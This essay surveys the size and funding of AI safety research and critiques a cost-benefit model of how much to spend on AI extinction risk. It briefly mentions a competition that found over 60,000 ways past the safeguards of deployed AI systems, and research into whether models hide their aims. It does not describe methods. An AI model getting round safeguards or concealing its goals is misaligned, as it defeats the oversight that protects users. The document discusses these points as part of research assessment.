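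The analysis based each organisation's count on its website, LinkedIn pages and publications, and called the result "an intuitive guess". The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Google DeepMind was listed with 30 technical safety researchers, but one reader thought the team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that each update included people missing from the previous one, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

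The conference papers suggest an even larger undercount. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150, about one in six, had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the authors were academics and company researchers, who may spend only part of their time on safety and would not be counted in a list of safety organisations.

The share of AI company staff who work on safety depends on which jobs count as safety work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that, among five leading developers, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and less than 1% at the company with the smallest. It also estimated that more than 500 people, mostly on the teams that turn a raw model into a product, were adjusting models to behave better. Counting them as safety researchers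 would nearly double the size of the technical safety field.

In a discussion of the 2025 staff estimate, one participant compared the number with the roughly 3,000 researchers who worked on the Human Genome Project and concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. The comparison figures came from a chatbot's web search, and unlike alignment, the genome project had a known method and a clear endpoint.

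### Money

Philanthropic funding is growing much faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expected, as of November, to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
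| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight others | about $32 million | about $238 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The real increase is probably smaller than the apparent tripling. Coefficient's billion dollars is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Some funders give through one another, so the total counts some money twice. The OpenAI Foundation had also not published a list of its AI grants by November. But even if Coefficient gave no more than it did in 2025, the expected total would be about $1.26 billion, more than twice the previous year's.

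AI investment this year is on track to exceed the output of a top-30 national economy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The thirtieth-largest economy produces roughly half a trillion dollars a year. On that basis, philanthropists are spending less than 40 cents on safety for every $100 that investors put into AI.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research. Most AI investment pays for chips and data centres, and safety research doesn't need to match that spending. The philanthropic total also leaves out the salaries of the companies' own safety teams and nearly all government spending on safety. The shares of staff and papers are a fairer comparison, and by those measures safety makes up a few per cent of AI research rather than a fraction of one per cent.

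### Papers that don't help, and papers that help sales

Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a trivial variation. A former financial trader who was new to the field had a language model find and summarise almost 4,000 papers for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. The trader concluded that most were "not substantive", and thinks that academics write them to build a reputation and that the number of papers makes the good ones harder to find. This is one newcomer's impression. ETO found that safety articles receive 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but those citations come from other academics, so they don't refute the trader's criticism.

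Neglect is harder to measure when safety research also improves products. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment research, but it also made chatbots worth paying for. Strauss and colleagues credit this work with bringing OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify research that brings no net safety benefit. They give the example of methods for supervising very capable systems, which could also let companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

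Such work can still reduce the risk. But companies will pay for it whether or not anyone worries about extinction, so a philanthropist or government adds little by funding more of it. The neglected research is the kind that doesn't help sell anything, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims. A total that includes both kinds can rise quickly while the neglected kind stays small.

### What remains undone

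The Singapore Consensus is the broadest recent statement of what researchers think is missing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities in the United States and China. They met in Singapore in May 2026 and published the result in July. Safety researchers can be expected to ask for more safety research, so their specific technical admissions are more informative than their general call for funding.

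Casper and Mindermann write that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour testers find is only a minimum, because a model may do worse in a situation nobody tried. Safeguards against misuse also remain weak. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways to get past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

Interpretability is the most popular subject at the conferences, with 657 papers, and some companies use it to check their models. But Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear whether its newer techniques beat much simpler methods. If they don't, a lot of work has produced little so far. Companies also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, though nobody has verified that the supervising systems are aligned. Researchers lack basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and of whether automated safety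 work is keeping pace.

Preventing some of the harms on the list would take more rules and enforcement rather than more research. Casper and Mindermann think that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### Is 8% a lot?

A sceptic can argue that AI safety research is no longer neglected. Its share of papers at the leading conferences has doubled since 2024, its funding may have tripled in a year, and most of its new authors come from outside the community that first warned about AI risk. Even in 2024, Semafor considered 30,000 safety papers a significant number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety existed before the Model T.

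The same table can also be read the opposite way. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 990, while the number of other papers rose by almost 8,300, or about eight for every extra safety paper. Those other papers were usually about making AI more capable. A reader of the staff estimate guessed that the number of people improving AI's capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff.

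Safety's share of AI research can mislead in both directions, because safety research doesn't have to grow in proportion to the whole field. A thousand new papers on recognising crop diseases would lower the share without making anyone less safe. Whatever its share, safety research needs to solve the safety problems before the systems that need the solutions arrive. The Singapore list suggests that several important problems are still open. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report also suggests this, since the review gave little weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

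The claim that hardly anyone works on AI safety was reasonable in 2019 and is wrong now. It is still nearly true of a few subjects, though lack of money may not be the reason. In September 2026 Coefficient began advertising for people to found new AI safety organisations, with grants that start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Because it has to advertise on that scale, it seems to be shorter of people who can run good projects than of money to fund them.

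## A cost-benefit estimate of what to spend on AI risk

Philanthropists expected to spend nearly $2 billion on AI safety in 2026. Whether that is too little depends on how much a lower risk is worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), and concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP), or more than $310 billion, every year for a decade. His basic argument is simple and fairly strong, but a units error makes the figures from his full model too high.

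### What a 1% risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Jones applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American output per person of about $85,000. If the danger could come at any time in the next two decades, people could spread the cost over twenty years and pay $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of output per person. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the money would remove the entire risk.

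Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that if AI is at least as dangerous, comparable spending could be worthwhile. An earlier study he co-wrote found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

The comparison makes large numbers seem less strange, but Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount. People were also reacting to a disease that was already killing their neighbours, and staying at home clearly made them safer. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* suggests climate change as another parallel, although its probabilities are easier to estimate. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change.

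### The model

Jones's model adds the question of whether spending works. A typical person lives through a period of T years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or stops being a danger. The person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, and chooses the spending, x, that makes this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

The first term is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption now. The second is the value of the life that follows, multiplied by the chance of surviving to live it. Spending lowers the risk of extinction, δ(x), according to this formula:

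δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, c, x | Income, consumption and spending on safety, per person | y = 1 | x is what the model solves for |
| u | Satisfaction from consumption | | |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
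| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| N, α | Number of people, and the effectiveness of their spending: αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ) | N = 1 | follows from ξ and T |
| T | Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| V | Value of the rest of a person's life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| β | Discount for benefits that come later | 0.99 to the power T | follows from T |

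No amount of spending removes the first part of the risk, (1 − φ) × δ₀. The second part falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The mark ′ means a rate of change. The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is what that dollar adds by making survival more likely. If the left side is larger even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

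To apply the condition, Jones considers a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. When the danger comes in ten years, 30 of those years will remain, so the $10 million becomes $7.5 million, or about 120 years of income after discounting. Spending can remove up to half of the 1% risk, and removing that half is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of income. As an approximate rule, Jones finds that it is best to spend nothing if ξ × T × 0.6 is less than 1. The baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

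Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the base risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

Jones chose the ranges and treated every value in them as equally likely, so these shares are not probabilities that a budget is right. The average is not a recommended budget either. If spending were useless in half of the runs and the best budget in the other half were 16% of GDP, the average would be 8%, which would not be the best budget in any run.

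### A life worth 120 decades

The baseline budget costs much more than its benefits are worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, and since a life is worth 120 years of income, that reduction is worth only 0.4 years. Even removing all of the preventable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of income, or 6% a year for ten years, so a budget of 15.8% is too high.

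The cause is that Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income. A life is then valued at 120 decades of income instead of 120 years, which makes every benefit ten times too large. With consistent units, the approximate rule no longer depends on T, and its baseline value is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget under Jones's baseline assumptions is zero.

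The simulation has the same problem. A rough recalculation suggests that spending nothing would be best in about five runs out of six, or in about half of them if the base risk can be as high as 10%. Jones's slides from August 2025 still used the original figures, and Gilson (2026) repeated the 8% average in an article for Stanford's business school.

The error does not affect the $5,000 calculation or make safety spending a waste. The baseline assumes that halving the preventable risk would take a year's GDP, roughly $30 trillion. That is more than 15,000 times what philanthropists expected to give in 2026. Research could be far more effective than the baseline assumes, because one good method can protect everybody.

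### Which assumption matters most

The following figures use Jones's baseline with consistent units and change one assumption at a time. The middle column shows the ceiling, the most it would be worth paying each year to remove all the preventable risk.

| Assumption | Ceiling, as a share of income | Value of the first dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 6% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.6% | $0.04 |
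| A year's GDP removes only a tenth of the preventable risk | 6% | $0.06 |
| Danger fifty years away, for a 40-year-old | 0% | $0 |
| Danger fifty years away, for a ten-year-old | 0.5% | $0.19 |
| Risk of 5% | 31% | $2.12 |
| 1% of a year's GDP removes half of the preventable risk | 6% | $42 |

If the risk is one-tenth as likely, each dollar spent on reducing it is worth a tenth as much. At a 5% risk, the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, spending is worthwhile even under Jones's pessimistic assumption about its effectiveness, and the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year.

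A later catastrophe lowers the estimated loss because the calculation counts only the years of life that people alive today would lose. If AI kills everyone in 50 years, a 40-year-old who expected to live to 80 loses nothing, but a 10-year-old with the same expectation loses 20 years.

The estimate depends most on how effectively spending reduces the risk, because the plausible values cover such a wide range. The first dollar could return 6 cents or $42, and nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Surveys show how large experts think the risk is, but no comparable survey shows how much an extra billion dollars would reduce it.

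More effective research does not always justify a larger budget. If spending 1% of a year's GDP could remove half of the preventable risk, the best budget would be about 0.5% of GDP a year, or $170 billion. If research were ten times more effective, the best budget would fall to about $27 billion, because a smaller sum would remove nearly all the preventable risk.

Whether to spend more also depends on the return on the next dollar, not the average return. In the $170 billion case, the average dollar returns about $11, but the last one returns only $1. A government that doubled the budget because of the high average would get back about a quarter of the extra money.

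At present, estimating the value of additional spending is more useful than estimating the ideal total. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it prevents 100 expected deaths. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. As long as the field receives only a couple of billion dollars a year, finding projects that do this seems much easier than finding $310 billion worth of them.

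### Only people alive today

None of these figures counts future generations, and including them raises the justified spending. Jones's published baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP when he adds one future generation as large as today's population. Both percentages contain the error, but the increase is in the right direction.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave out future generations. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They say that an argument based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future would demand extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject that, but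 they already accept cost-benefit analysis.

This approach works best when the danger is near. If it is fifty years away, most of the people it would kill are now children or not yet born, so the case for spending depends much more on how much today's adults care about them.

Counting only living people can also support taking large risks to develop AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Jones (2024) similarly found that if AI halved death rates, even quite cautious people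 should accept about a 25% risk of extinction to get it.

Bostrom asks when to build superintelligence, whereas Jones, in a 2025 paper, assumes that somebody will build it and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Someone who accepts the risk of building it would still want to reduce that risk.

### Can anyone use numbers this uncertain?

The probabilities in these calculations are opinions, like the survey answers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for estimating them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

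A reader who shares that last doubt can use a lower risk. Shulman and Thornley answer the broader objection by pointing out that estimates often don't need to be accurate as long as they are high enough to pass some threshold. This argument works well for cheap projects, which are worthwhile even if the risk is quite small, but poorly for spending 1% of GDP, where the answer depends on whether the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 5%. Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari suggests considering ambiguity aversion, in which a planner who can't settle on one probability prepares for the worst plausible one.

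The cost of safety work may be even harder to measure. Lashkari observes that many ways of reducing the risk also slow AI development, so part of their cost is the delay to AI's benefits. Jones's model assumes that safety spending has no effect on AI progress.

There may also be too few useful projects to spend the money on. If 1% of American GDP went to the estimated 1,400 people who work on AI safety worldwide, each would have more than $220 million a year. Jones does not say how to spend so much. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, suggests paying for top scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Slowing AI down could cost hundreds of billions of dollars without employing more researchers, much as lockdowns did in the pandemic. But these policies are different from research, and each needs its own evidence that it works.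 In his slides, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify, but this assumes that enough good uses exist.

Surveys of specialists might help find the best research projects. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked which technical problems researchers could work on to reduce severe harm from AI the most. But it counted any harm that killed more than 100 people or cost over $10 billion as severe, so the best project by that standard may not be the best one for preventing extinction.

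### Too many dangers to pay for

The same method could justify spending on a long list of speculative dangers. At $5,000 per person per year for each 1% risk, seventeen such risks would use up all of American output. Jones's model partly avoids this because consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more of it, so each new danger would get less money than the one before. The model's optimal spending is also zero when the risk is very small or spending barely reduces it. But a well-founded 1% estimate and an invented one produce the same result, so somebody has to compare the evidence for each danger before putting a number into the formula.

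The case for spending on AI risk also depends on what else the money could do. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. That is one two-thousandth of the $10 million in Jones's calculation, and the benefit is nearly certain.

This objection is strong against a donor who can spend money anywhere and would accept $10 million per life for AI safety. It is weaker against Jones, who asks what a government should pay to protect its own citizens. AI safety might also pass the stricter test, because extinction would kill people in every country. A billion dollars that lowered the risk by one in 40,000 would prevent 200,000 expected deaths worldwide, at $5,000 each. Whether any existing project is that effective remains an open question.

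Governments do not normally spend as much on rare disasters as this method suggests. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted Jones's main conclusion but tested it against asteroid defence. She estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion and halved the risk from asteroids. This lowered each American's chance of dying over ten years by 12 in a million, or about 4,000 expected deaths prevented. The spending came to roughly $750,000 per death prevented, a tenth of Jones's figure of $7.5 million.

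The government may value a life at more than the $750,000 this comparison implies. It may have bought the cheapest protection first and found that the next improvement would cost far more. Chevalier assumes that each dollar achieves as much as the last, and acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if later dollars achieve less.

Her other explanations are harder to answer. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, though they could also regard it as worse. Because the odds are subjective, the public cannot easily judge whether politicians are spending enough. Countries can also leave the cost to others, because safer AI protects even those that paid nothing. And if the United States restricted its own AI industry, other countries might take more risks to get ahead. These are reasons to expect too little spending, but they don't lower the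 amount that would be worthwhile if countries could agree to share the cost.

### A rival estimate

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives much higher figures than Jones. They calculate the share of consumption an ideal planner would give up every year, forever, to get a future of safe and rapid growth. In the April 2026 version, that share is at least 10% even when the chance of immediate extinction is only 1%, with another 1% chance fifty years later. It is 87.5% when the chance of immediate extinction is 10% and safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year.

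These figures are upper limits on what would be worth spending, because Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of removing the risk completely. They don't estimate what any programme would cost or how well it would work, and they would need both estimates to support their conclusion that the present underinvestment is "colossal".

Their results also show how much the value of avoiding a distant extinction depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Avoiding certain extinction in a hundred years is worth 92% of consumption at a rate of 3%, but only 27% at 5%. The same change in the rate lowers the value of avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction only from 87.5% to 81%.

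*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who expect extinction become less patient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity can expect to survive for 100 years, and lowering the risk to 0.9% adds 11 years. At a yearly risk of 10%, it can expect to survive for only 10 years, and lowering the risk to 9.9% adds about five weeks. The paradox applies to dangers that return every year. With a single period of danger, as in Jones's model, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

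### What to pay for early

Jones's model has one budget for the whole period, so it cannot show when to spend the money. Lashkari points out that people will learn more about the danger as AI develops, which is a reason to save some of the money for later. But some of that knowledge comes from safety research, and early findings can be useful for longer. If the next three years are equally dangerous, a method that lowers the risk by a tenth helps in all three if researchers find it now, but only in the last if they find it in two years.

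Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this for an AI company whose systems go from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and finds that moving computing power from customers to safety, with a larger share early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose about two months' worth of normal service over the period.

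The size of these reductions follows from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces knowledge, so it is not evidence that real research works this well. The reason for starting early is more general. Knowledge found at the beginning reduces all later danger, and computing power is worth less to customers while the models are still relatively weak.

Starting early therefore helps most with research whose results will carry over to later models, such as ways to tell whether a model is hiding its aims. It also helps with work that extra money can't speed up much, such as training researchers and agreeing on how to verify safety rules. Comparing safety methods on present systems is also worth funding now, because it could provide some of the evidence about effectiveness that every estimate of the right budget lacks.
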